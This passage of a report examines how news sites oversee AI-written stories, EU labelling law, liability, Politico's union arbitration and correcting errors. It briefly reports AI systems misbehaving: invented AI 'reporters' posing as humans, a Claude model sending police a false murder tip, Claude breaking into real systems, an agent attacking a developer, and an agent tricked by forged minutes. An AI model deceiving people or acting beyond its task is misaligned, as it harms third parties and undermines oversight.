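At Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is the only human employee and checks every AI-written draft. Larger publishers have also kept a person at the end of the process. In February 2026 Ana Jakimovska, head of AI strategy at Mediahuis, described an experiment in automating what the company calls first-line news, the basic reports that every outlet carries (Tobitt, *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*). Under the plan, a commissioning agent that knows each newspaper's audience picks the stories, and other agents write, edit, find pictures, and check for legal and factual problems. A person then reviews and publishes the result.

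Jakimovska called the results very encouraging. The company has about 2,000 journalists, so it has enough staff to review stories, and it aims to give them more time for original reporting. The risk is that the company measures success by time saved, because the easiest way to save more is to give each reviewer more stories. The fact-checking agent is supposed to flag anything worrying, which should help a busy reviewer find the weak spots but may also encourage them to skim whatever it hasn't flagged.

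People start and finish each step in Cleveland.com's system, so it isn't an agent by this report's definition, but it is a useful comparison because of who does the checking. Reporters gather the facts and give their notes to Joshua Newman, an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses a version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. Newman and the reporter both check it. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that quotes are what the AI is most likely to get wrong. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the work, said that errors come up but none had been published.

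She can report only the errors that somebody noticed, and Newman had started just the month before. But the arrangement has two strengths. The reporter was there when the farmer spoke, so they can often spot a wrong quote from memory and settle any doubt with their notes, whereas a reviewer at the end of a chain of agents has to look everything up. The newsroom also kept its output at the same number of stories a week, so the checkers didn't have to work faster to keep up with the software. It used the time saved to give reporters an extra day in the field.

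Tucson Daily Brief handles the stories it considers important much as Cleveland.com does. Its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting and says the drafts are about 90% ready when he gets them. That level of quality is probably dangerous, because a checker can easily approve a draft that is usually fine without the careful reading a half-wrong one would get. The remaining 10% could include the result of a vote.

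### Acutus and the 44-second review

The Wire by Acutus is the news site whose invented reporter, "Michael Chen", asked the lawyer Nathan Calvin for an interview. It launched on 29 December 2025. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project, investigated the site, and Landymore relayed the findings in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. An AI detector classed 97% of the site's articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's publicly accessible code is stronger evidence, because it contained fields for background information that an AI would use to write the story and for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

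According to details in the site's news feed, articles went through a five-step review, and a person carried out one of the steps. The whole review took a median of 44 seconds.

In 44 seconds, an AI model can read a whole article, correct the spelling, compare each quote with the interview transcript and look for claims without a source. A person reading at an ordinary speed gets through about 180 words in that time, even if the other four steps are instant. They could notice a headline about the wrong person, an absurd opening paragraph or a missing photo, but they couldn't read most articles to the end, let alone open a source or phone somebody who has been accused of something. They also couldn't have discovered from the text alone that Michael Chen didn't exist.

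The figure may understate the human work. A person might have read a draft before the recorded review began, and the timer might have measured only the last few clicks. People also seem to have influenced the stories much earlier, since somebody could supply the background and suggest the questions. If so, people shaped what Acutus's stories would argue more than the review indicates, but did very little to check whether the stories were true.

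The evidence for the site's political connections is indirect. Many of its articles promoted the AI industry or attacked its critics. Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, repeatedly shared the site's articles and made two of the only four posts on X that linked to it. Novus works for Targeted Victory, whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, a political fundraising group with $125 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the group's funders.

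Model Republic infers that the group may be using Acutus to push its political agenda. That is possible, but a publicist sharing articles doesn't show who pays for them or decides what they say. Landymore calls the connections circumstantial. OpenAI hadn't answered Landymore's questions by publication, and the article includes no response from Acutus.

### For and against reading everything

Merket has made the most direct case for publishing some stories without a human reading them first. He told Kahn that his editorial responsibility "begins before an article even exists", when he sets the standards, decides what the system may publish automatically and designs the safeguards that stop it. If a story is wrong or unfair, he said, "it is my problem to fix". On this view, writing rules is a form of editing, and one good rule can improve thousands of stories.

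Salkever, a former BusinessWeek journalist who now edits for two software foundations, develops the same idea. Traditional editors extend their judgement by hiring reporters and slowly teaching them what matters. Merket can write some of that judgement into rules about what to watch, which stories need better sourcing and which must come back to him. Salkever works for an organisation that promotes AI agents, but the comparison is reasonable. Newspaper editors have always let trusted reporters file minor items with little supervision, though they could also ask those reporters what they had seen and dismiss the careless ones.

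The usual practical arguments for review by exception are speed, cost and attention. Speed matters a lot for some news. Ingram points out that Bloomberg can charge tens of thousands of dollars for its terminals because traders want information first, and thinks a site that can publish a readable story in six minutes "is going to win every time". But Merket himself chose the Black Hat story, RuntimeWire's best example of speed. The agents saved time on research and writing, and the site still had a three-hour lead even though he made the decision to publish. The stories that go out without his reading them are mostly routine, and being first is worth less for those. For routine stories, review by exception helps mainly by letting the site publish while Merket is asleep or camping.

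RuntimeWire costs about $100 a day to run, not counting the time of Merket, who says he works 14 to 16 hours a day. Reading the other eight stories before publication would take him 40 minutes at five minutes each, but he already reads them afterward, so he would mostly be moving that time forward. Checking each story against its sources might take 20 minutes, or more than two and a half hours in total, and he plainly doesn't have that much time.

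The argument about attention is stronger, at least for busier sites. The human approvers in Anthropic's test caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A person reviewing Moj Kraj's 100 drafts a day would probably do better with a good selection of 20, but one reader might stay alert through all 21 of RuntimeWire's daily stories.

However, the AI that decides which stories need a person can make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote them. Saving editors' attention helps only if the system sends them the right stories. Risky stories can contain wrong names, dates and amounts, but so can routine ones, which readers have less reason to doubt.

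Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, doubts that established journalists will hand over this much control. He told WIRED that they like to decide on wording and framing themselves, to protect a story's integrity, legality and accuracy. His reasoning is also an objection to RuntimeWire's rule, which puts legality ahead of integrity and accuracy. A story can be accurate in every sentence and still have the wrong emphasis, as WIRED thought the Black Hat story did. None of the rules in the table for picking out risky stories covers wrong emphasis. A person would be certain to see such a story only at Journal Métro, Mediahuis and Cleveland.com, where people read every draft.

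Diakopoulos also isn't sure that AI-written news sites have much of an audience. RuntimeWire's first 1,627 articles averaged about 126 page views each, and Merket says some get almost none. But in a study due for publication, Diakopoulos and a colleague found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude drew on AI-written sources 16% of the time across four topics. A wrong funding figure might therefore reach far more people through a chatbot's answer than through RuntimeWire's own page, and those people would have little reason to look for a correction.

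Ingram is more relaxed than Diakopoulos about who or what writes the news. He compares the dispute to the old one over whether bloggers were journalists, and thinks what matters is whether somebody cares about the facts and tries to get them right. He admires Merket for publicising the site's misses as well as its successes, but expects others to use the same tools for worse purposes. By his standard, a site could publish some stories unread and still be doing journalism, provided its operator seriously tries to find out how often they are wrong.

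Merket could test the risk rating without much extra work. Each day the software could pick two of the eight low-risk stories at random and mix them in, without marking them, with the ones he reads before publication. After a month he would have read about 60 of them. If they needed as many changes as the stories the agents had rated risky, he would know that the rating didn't help find mistakes and that the other six stories a day needed reading too.

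## What law and union contracts require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label text that AI has written or altered if it informs the public on matters of public interest. They can leave the label off only if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. News sites in the EU therefore need to know which of their AI-written stories a person read before publication. American publishers answer mainly to ordinary contract, negligence and defamation law, and some have also signed union contracts that restrict how they use AI.

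### The EU's labelling rule

The duty falls on the deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. A publisher that rents a model from a large AI company is a deployer, but the journalists it employs are not. The Act is binding, and two documents from 2026 explain how to follow it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, give its interpretation of Article 50, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, contains steps that companies can commit to. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the three texts, signing the Code is voluntary and isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

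The guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly, to include local politics, public services, health, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that people may want to debate. One of their examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, which is close to what the harbour town's agent writes every night. Product descriptions usually fall outside the rule, so the lamp shop can leave its agent's descriptions unlabelled unless they make claims about matters such as safety or sustainability. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it doesn't count as published.

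The retired teacher with the page of country walks doesn't have to label anything, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption would end if the page regularly earned money, for instance from advertisements.

A publisher outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees that people in the EU will use its output. The guidelines' example is a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) posted on the open internet. The rule may therefore cover an English-language news site in Texas, although the guidelines give no example for text.

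Readers must be able to notice the label when they first see the text, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough. Publishers who sign the Code put the letters "AI" in a clear place, such as near the headline, and the Commission offers a free icon for this. Signatories can label only the AI-written part of an article where that makes sense.

### What counts as review

Under the European Commission's guidelines, human review means that somebody with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content doesn't qualify.

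A publisher could try to rely on "control" instead of "review". Ryan Merket, for example, might argue that he has editorial control over the RuntimeWire stories he doesn't read, because he wrote the rules for publishing them and can withdraw any of them. The guidelines leave little room for this argument, since having an editorial policy isn't enough. In one of their examples, a second AI system reviews and edits articles while a person checks only the grammar, and those articles need a label. On that reading, the stories that Redazione Zero publishes after only AI models have checked them would also need a label, if the rule applies to them.

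Editorial responsibility is a separate condition. A person or company must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find that person's or company's contact details easily. An AI editor such as Forkast's "editor-mind" can't fill this role because it is not legally a person or a company.

The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change to a story after the editor has approved it. The publisher then has to treat the result as unreviewed AI text. Rewriting the opening would count as a substantive change, though correcting a comma presumably wouldn't.

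### Records and existing procedures

The European Commission's Code requires few records. A publisher that signs it and relies on the exemption must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and give an overview of the procedures and staff it uses for review, but it doesn't have to document each review. The requirements scale with the publisher's size, so a one-person site could probably meet them with a single page.

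Established media companies can do less to rely on the exemption from labelling. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they can use their existing editorial procedures and professional standards if they count as media service providers under the European Media Freedom Act and are already covered by media law or a self-regulatory system. A newspaper that belongs to a press council can probably keep most of its current procedures, while a new site run by one person and seven agents will usually have to write its own.

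It isn't clear how far established publishers can rely on their existing review procedures. A newspaper may have long given news agency copy only a glance before printing it, because it trusts the agency's editors. If it gives an AI draft the same glance, nobody has done the fact-checking that the guidelines call a minimum. But the newspaper could argue in its defence that it followed an existing procedure, since the guidelines define review "without prejudice" to such procedures.

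Without individual records, false claims of review will be harder to disprove. The overview of staff might still help an authority. For example, if a site publishes 40 items a day and has one editor with an hour to review them, each item gets 90 seconds on average. An honest publisher still has a good reason to keep an action log. A line recording who read each story and when takes seconds to write and would be useful evidence if somebody complained.

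The Code also has a drafting problem: read literally, it leaves out some text that the Act requires publishers to label. It defines the text it covers as text that has had no review or control and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. That excludes a story that nobody read before publication but that has a named responsible editor. The publisher still has to label that story, because the Act's exemption requires both review or control and editorial responsibility.

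By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Publishers that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The guidelines recommend that they compare those methods with the Code's measures and warn that authorities will probably want more information from them. For a small site that intends to comply, signing is probably less work.

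### A site that reads half its stories

Suppose the harbour town is in Ireland, and its news site now publishes 20 AI-written items a day. The morning editor reads ten of them before publication, and the software publishes the other ten unread.

The test applies to each text. The ten items that the editor reads need no label if the editor checks the facts, is free to reject the items, and works for a site that names whoever is responsible for them. The ten unread items need a label if they inform the public on a matter of public interest. A story about a planning decision clearly does, while one about the winner of the flower show probably doesn't. Sorting them would take up time the site set up its agent to save, so it would be simpler to label all ten unread items.

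A legal-risk rating like RuntimeWire's doesn't affect whether an item needs a label. An item about a new bus route is unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, but it concerns a public service, so it needs a label if nobody has checked it. An editor's review at nine in the morning doesn't help the people who saw the item without a label at two. The site might argue that it can remove the label after the editor checks the item, but the Code refers to review before publication, so it would be safer to leave the label on.

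If the site follows the rule honestly, its readers can tell which AI-written stories nobody checked. But an owner who thinks the label puts readers off has a reason to cheat. The editor could remove every label in five minutes by opening each of the ten remaining items and clicking "approve" after 30 seconds. The guidelines reject such cursory approval, but readers couldn't tell it from a real review.

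### Agents that contact people

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Under the European Commission's guidelines, agents that book things, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts should disclose that they are artificial and also on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the guidelines say the provider should instruct the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. They suggest putting an AI label at the top of an email.

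The Act's text requires disclosing only that the system is AI. Only the guidelines call for disclosing whom the agent represents, so a provider could dispute that part in court.

This duty can fall on small operators too. A company that builds its own chatbot and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. If The Dissent's invented reporter Devon Park had emailed a council in Ireland, Dakota Carrasco, who built the site, could have been responsible as the provider.

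Scott Shambaugh needed to know who MJ Rathbun was acting for. OpenClaw's free licence wouldn't automatically exempt it from Article 50, which also applies to open-source AI systems. But even if the software had included an instruction for the agent to name its operator, the operator might have deleted it. The guidelines mention, but don't require, digital identity wallets that could hold verified information about an agent and its authority, which would be harder to fake.

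### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two applies, so a news site with a turnover of €200,000 would face at most €6,000. National authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a site that relies on agents for most of its work, losing the system could be much worse than the fine.

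Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, which can also act on its own initiative. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that effective enforcement requires member states to designate their authorities properly and give them adequate resources. No fine for an unlabelled news story appears to have become public in the first four months. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, published in June, Garina (2026) expected the uncertainty to last until authorities showed how they would assess compliance in practice. That still seems right for AI-written news.

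Unlabelled AI text may become easier to find. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers that sign the Code add an invisible watermark to text of at least 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). An authority could look for watermarks in unlabelled stories, but it would still have to find out whether an editor had read them.

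### Who pays when an agent causes harm

A person harmed by a false story can still sue if the story was labelled as AI-written. That claim, like a claim for compensation by a customer whom an agent misled, depends on older areas of law rather than Article 50. Operators have had little success in blaming the software.

The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference and denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own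 actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies well to the lamp shop. If the shop's agent wrongly tells a customer to throw away a cracked lamp and buy a replacement at the shop's expense, the shop will struggle to argue that the agent, not the shop, made the promise.

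Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has ruled out a similar defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. So if Shambaugh had sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator couldn't have won by proving that the agent wrote the attack by itself. Shambaugh would still have had to identify the operator and prove defamation.

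Courts have reached different results on defamation by AI, partly because the facts differed. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had received a false answer from ChatGPT that Walters was accused of embezzlement, but didn't believe it and published nothing. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show negligence or damage. In the other case, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted a false claim on X about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg treated the claim as xAI's own and temporarily barred the company from repeating it. A news site that publishes an agent's story under its own name is more like xAI, because it presents the claim to the public and expects readers to believe it.

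An agent can also commit its operator to a deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all American states have adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The operator can still raise the usual defences, such as fraud. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine gave away its stock after a journalist sent it forged board minutes. A real shop that lost goods this way would have a good argument for getting them back, but a much weaker one if a customer had simply asked for a discount and the agent had agreed.

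Someone harmed by an agent will usually seek compensation from its operator, because that is who they dealt with. The operator can try to recover the money from the provider, but providers' standard terms often limit what they will pay. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive treats software as a product. If a defect in the software injures someone or damages private property or data, its makers can be liable even if nobody proves negligence. A business like PocketOS couldn't have used the directive to recover its losses, because it compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

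### New York's proposal

None of this requires American news sites to have a person read a story before publishing it. New York's proposed FAIR News Act, which Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic introduced in early 2026, would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication.

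The bill would impose both requirements, whereas an EU publisher can choose between a label and a proper review. That would matter for a site like RuntimeWire, because Merket couldn't keep publishing eight unread stories a day just by labelling them. But the bill is still a proposal, and if it hasn't passed when New York's two-year legislative term ends with 2026, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

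### The Politico contract and its two tools

Some American journalists have won similar protections through their unions. The Washington-Baltimore News Guild's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* with the political news company Politico, dated 1 February 2024, covers the PEN Guild, the union unit for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) summarises the AI article in Politico's union contract. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. If it uses AI in newsgathering, it must follow its own ethical standards and involve human oversight. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes what appears to be the same clause but calls it Politico's formal AI policy. In the quoted wording, newsgathering includes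 collecting, organising, recording and maintaining information.

The dispute concerned two Politico tools. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October, displayed prominently on Politico's homepage. Report Builder, which Politico developed with the company Capitol AI and launched in March 2025, let subscribers to Politico Pro, its paid policy service, generate reports of about 500 words from Politico's archive. It isn't clear that either tool was an agent, but the dispute is relevant to agents because both tools showed readers AI-written text that nobody had approved.

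NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) lists some of the errors the union alleged. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and misattributed political actions. Report Builder treated Roe v. Wade as current law, although the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, and made up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

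The union alleged that Politico quietly removed the errors from the summaries without following its normal corrections procedure. In its later account of the ruling, the union said the summaries "were not corrected". Both could be true if Politico deleted the errors without telling readers.

### Management's defence

Before the hearing, Politico said it took its obligations under the contract seriously, Talking Biz News reported. The hearing took place on 11 July 2025, and Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, obtained the transcript. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes Nieman Lab's account of testimony by Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief. Schatz conceded that he wouldn't publish some of Report Builder's output on Politico's website because it did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards didn't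 apply because the tool sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he also said, according to MediaPost.

Politico's argument is partly circular, because it chose not to have editors review the reports and then gave the lack of review as a reason why editorial standards didn't apply. The argument had some basis in the contract, since the oversight clause is about newsgathering and a tool that repackages old articles for a subscriber is arguably doing something else. But the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists' bylined work, so a subscriber could reasonably have assumed that Politico stood behind them.

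Accounts also differ on how much oversight Live Summaries had. MediaPost says a tool called LETO, apparently the one behind the summaries, was under editorial control but worked so fast that editors could barely keep up. The union says the arbitrator found that Politico published the summaries without human editing. Editors may have had the power to change the text but no time to do so before readers saw it. Under the EU guidelines, that probably wouldn't count as editorial control either.

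### The ruling and the agreement to shut the tools down

On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both tools had broken its union contract. The company hadn't given the union the required notice or a chance to bargain, and it had provided no human oversight. He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" couldn't yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. His criticism is limited to what these two tools did, and an AI system whose drafts an editor checked would be a different case. Most of what is public about the ruling comes from the union, including the findings reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025).

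Ponsford also printed the response from Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris. They said they respected the decision and promised to meet their commitments under the contract, and they didn't dispute any of the findings. Most of their statement was about how quickly AI was changing the news business and how Politico must not be left behind. Mathias Döpfner, who runs Politico's owner, Axel Springer, has told staff they need to explain themselves only if they didn't use AI. A product team under that pressure could easily see a 60-day notice period as an obstacle.

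The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. On 22 May 2026 the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would close Report Builder and would not bring back Live Summaries. According to the announcement (Floyd, 2026), the process began with grievances in August 2024. Those grievances could only have been about the convention coverage, since Report Builder didn't exist until seven months later.

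The union got what it wanted, but the agreement came nearly two years after the first grievance. The agreement to shut down Report Builder was reached in May, about six months after the arbitrator ruled against it, so the tool seems to have stayed available during that time. Subscribers who relied on its reports in those months weren't parties to the case, and the union didn't mention any compensation or corrections for them in its announcements.

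### What the ruling binds

The ruling binds Politico and the union under their contract. It isn't a court judgment, and an arbitrator interpreting a different contract could decide otherwise. The union calls it an important precedent for the American news industry, which is fair if that means other unions can cite it and negotiate for similar clauses. But a newsroom without such a clause has no duty to follow it.

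Politico can still introduce another AI tool after the ruling if it gives notice, bargains in good faith where the contract requires it, and provides human oversight for any use in newsgathering. The duty to bargain doesn't necessarily give the union a veto. A small tool that doesn't materially affect anyone's job may not trigger the notice period.

The contract restricted Politico more than Article 50(4) would have. In the EU, Live Summaries on a public homepage would need a label, but with one, Politico could have published them without anyone reading them first. Report Builder might not have needed a label under that rule, because each report went to the subscriber who had requested it, much like the private chatbot summary in the Commission's guidelines. The union could challenge both tools because the contract regulated how Politico used AI as well as what it told readers.

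Contracts like this need employees who can organise and enforce them. The PEN Guild had more than 200 members and a lawyer, and it sustained a two-year dispute. One-person sites such as RuntimeWire and The Dissent have nobody who could file a grievance.

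## How errors are found, corrected and undone

Suppose that at two in the morning the harbour town's agent publishes its false item about a nightclub beside a school. A parent emails the site at seven. The morning editor cuts off the agent's access to the publishing system, restores the previous version of the page, calls the nightclub owner and the school, and then posts a correction. That afternoon the editor discovers that the agent had matched two planning applications by street name, and changes the software to match applications by reference number.

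The editor needed to stop the agent before restoring the page, because otherwise the agent might have put the nightclub back the next morning. The correction started only because the parent wrote in.

### Noticing an error nobody complains about

An Anthropic model made an error on 18 July 2026 that nobody noticed for more than two months. The company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip at 11:27 p.m., claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

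Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police say the company told them on 7 October, after 81 days. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, when the two sides met. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

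Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. That seems true of the tip, but only because it ended up in spam. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent part of the summer looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review. It needed some time to establish what had happened, but a two-line warning on 28 September would have been enough for the police to find the tip and ignore it. Most of the delay came earlier, because the police had never seen the tip and so couldn't complain about it, and somebody at Anthropic had to find it in the company's records.

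A search of an agent's records can miss incidents, so the number an operator reports may be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found nothing else as serious.

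A small operator has far fewer records to search. The lamp shop's agent makes about 100 requests a day, and most of them only look something up. Reading just the requests that reached someone outside the shop, such as emails, refunds and web forms, would have let the owner spot a false police tip the same evening.

### Stopping the agent and rolling back

Once someone has noticed an error, the operator should stop the agent by removing its access. If a lamp shop's agent is refunding customers twice, the owner should cancel its key to the payment account, because the agent may misread a message telling it to stop. The owner should also copy the log of the agent's actions somewhere safe before restoring anything. If the log is stored in the system being restored, going back to last night's version could erase the record of what went wrong.

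Rollback means returning a system or publication to its state before the agent's action. It works well if the system keeps old versions and nobody outside has acted on the new one.

| What the agent did | What the operator can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled a draft | The previous draft | Nothing, if nobody relied on it |
| Changed software | The previous code | Whatever the faulty code did while it ran, such as charging customers twice |
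| Deleted a database | The newest backup | A gap since that backup, which was three months at PocketOS until its host recovered the data |
| Set a wrong price | The old price | Orders placed at the wrong one |
| Sent an email | Nothing | Whatever the recipient learned or did because of it |
| Published a false story | The page | Copies on other sites, and what readers believe |

If an agent emails a shop's customer something wrong or publishes an error on a news site, the operator can only try to repair the mistake by sending another email or publishing a correction. The operator can't make sure that the right people read it.

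A correction may not reach every copy of a story. Poynter (2018) describes an Associated Press report that a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, had been beaten to death. He had survived, and the agency corrected the story six days later, but the false version stayed up on the websites of The Seattle Times, ABC News, Fox News and others. The agency's standards editor, John Daniszewski, said it was up to those organisations to carry the correction. No AI was involved, but an agent that posts a story to a website, a newsletter and three social media accounts creates the same problem for its operator within seconds.

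### Correcting the record

Deleting a false story is the easiest response, but people who have already read it will go on believing it. The Online News Association warns journalists that deleting an erroneous tweet doesn't by itself acknowledge the error and can allow misinformation to spread. Politico's union similarly complained that the company had quietly removed errors from its AI summaries.

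Forkast, the site run by AI editors, has stricter rules on paper. It appends a notice to a story with a wrong date or name, and puts an editor's note at the top if the framing or sourcing was wrong. Retracted stories stay online, marked as retracted, with an explanation. The site aims to fix clear errors within two hours and complicated ones within 24. However, the AI editor that approves stories also decides whether complaints about them are justified, so if it misread a source the first time, it may well do so again.

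### Ars Technica's invented quotes

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh because it contained quotes that Shambaugh had never said or written. Benj Edwards, one of the two journalists who wrote the article, introduced the false quotes while using AI tools for research, and no autonomous agent was responsible.

Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, was working in bed with COVID and a fever on Friday 13 February, adding material from Shambaugh's latest blog post to a draft from the day before. In a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, Edwards said he had tried to extract exact quotes from the post with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find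 out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He didn't check it against the post before using it.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* includes one of the false quotes, about the boundary between human intent and machine output, which "will grow harder to trace". Shambaugh could reasonably have said this, so the fabrication was hard to spot without opening his blog.

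Shambaugh noticed and added a note to his blog saying that he hadn't spoken to Ars Technica and that the quotes weren't his. Aftermath reports that readers noticed too, including some of the site's regular commenters. Edwards said he asked his boss to take the article down because he was too ill to fix it.

According to 404 Media, the article disappeared later that Friday. For the next two days the link led to an error page. On Sunday afternoon, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), which called the false quotes "a serious failure of our standards". Fisher apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and said the site had reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. Edwards posted his own apology on Bluesky that day and said management had told him not to comment before it did.

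Ars Technica later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. On 27 February the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the comments under the note. Lawson wrote that the review was complete, declined to discuss personnel and promised readers a guide to how the site uses AI.

Ars Technica removed the false quotes within hours but took longer to explain why. Aftermath objected to Ars deleting the story, since publications normally correct a flawed story and leave it up. Ars's note also didn't list the false quotes, so a reader who remembered a line from the article couldn't tell whether Shambaugh had written it. An archived copy of the original, including the quotes, still exists.

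### The reporter and the editing process

There is a good case for blaming Edwards. He took full responsibility and said that Kyle Orland, his co-author, had no part in the error. Ars Technica's policy already banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. Aftermath points out that Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages of plain English, so Edwards had little need for software to find quotes in it. He chose the tools himself, unlike the Air France pilots in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

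But the ban could not have prevented this mistake, because Edwards believed the quotes were real and thought he was following the rule. A later check was needed to catch the error, and neither his statement nor Fisher's note mentions anyone else comparing the quotes with the blog post. The article cited the post, and searching the post for each quote would have taken about a minute. Orland trusted Edwards to supply accurate quotes, as colleagues normally do. Edwards had already missed two days of work that week, which was a good reason for someone else to take over the story or hold it until Monday.

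Edwards made the error, but Ars Technica apparently had no routine check that would have caught it, and dismissing him does not add one. Other newsrooms have had related problems when no reporter was ill. Columbia Journalism Review mentions a New York Times correction over a remark wrongly attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. It also reports that evening roundups at the Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy paper, mixed up the days of the week when journalists used the company's AI tool. In another case, McClatchy said its journalists had reviewed an article and confirmed that it was factual, but an editor had to change it shortly after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

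### Three corrections in nearly 2,000 stories

Ars Technica's error became public quickly because the person it misquoted read the article and had a well-known blog. RuntimeWire's stories get far fewer readers. WIRED reported that by August 2026 the site had published nearly 2,000 stories and issued three corrections.

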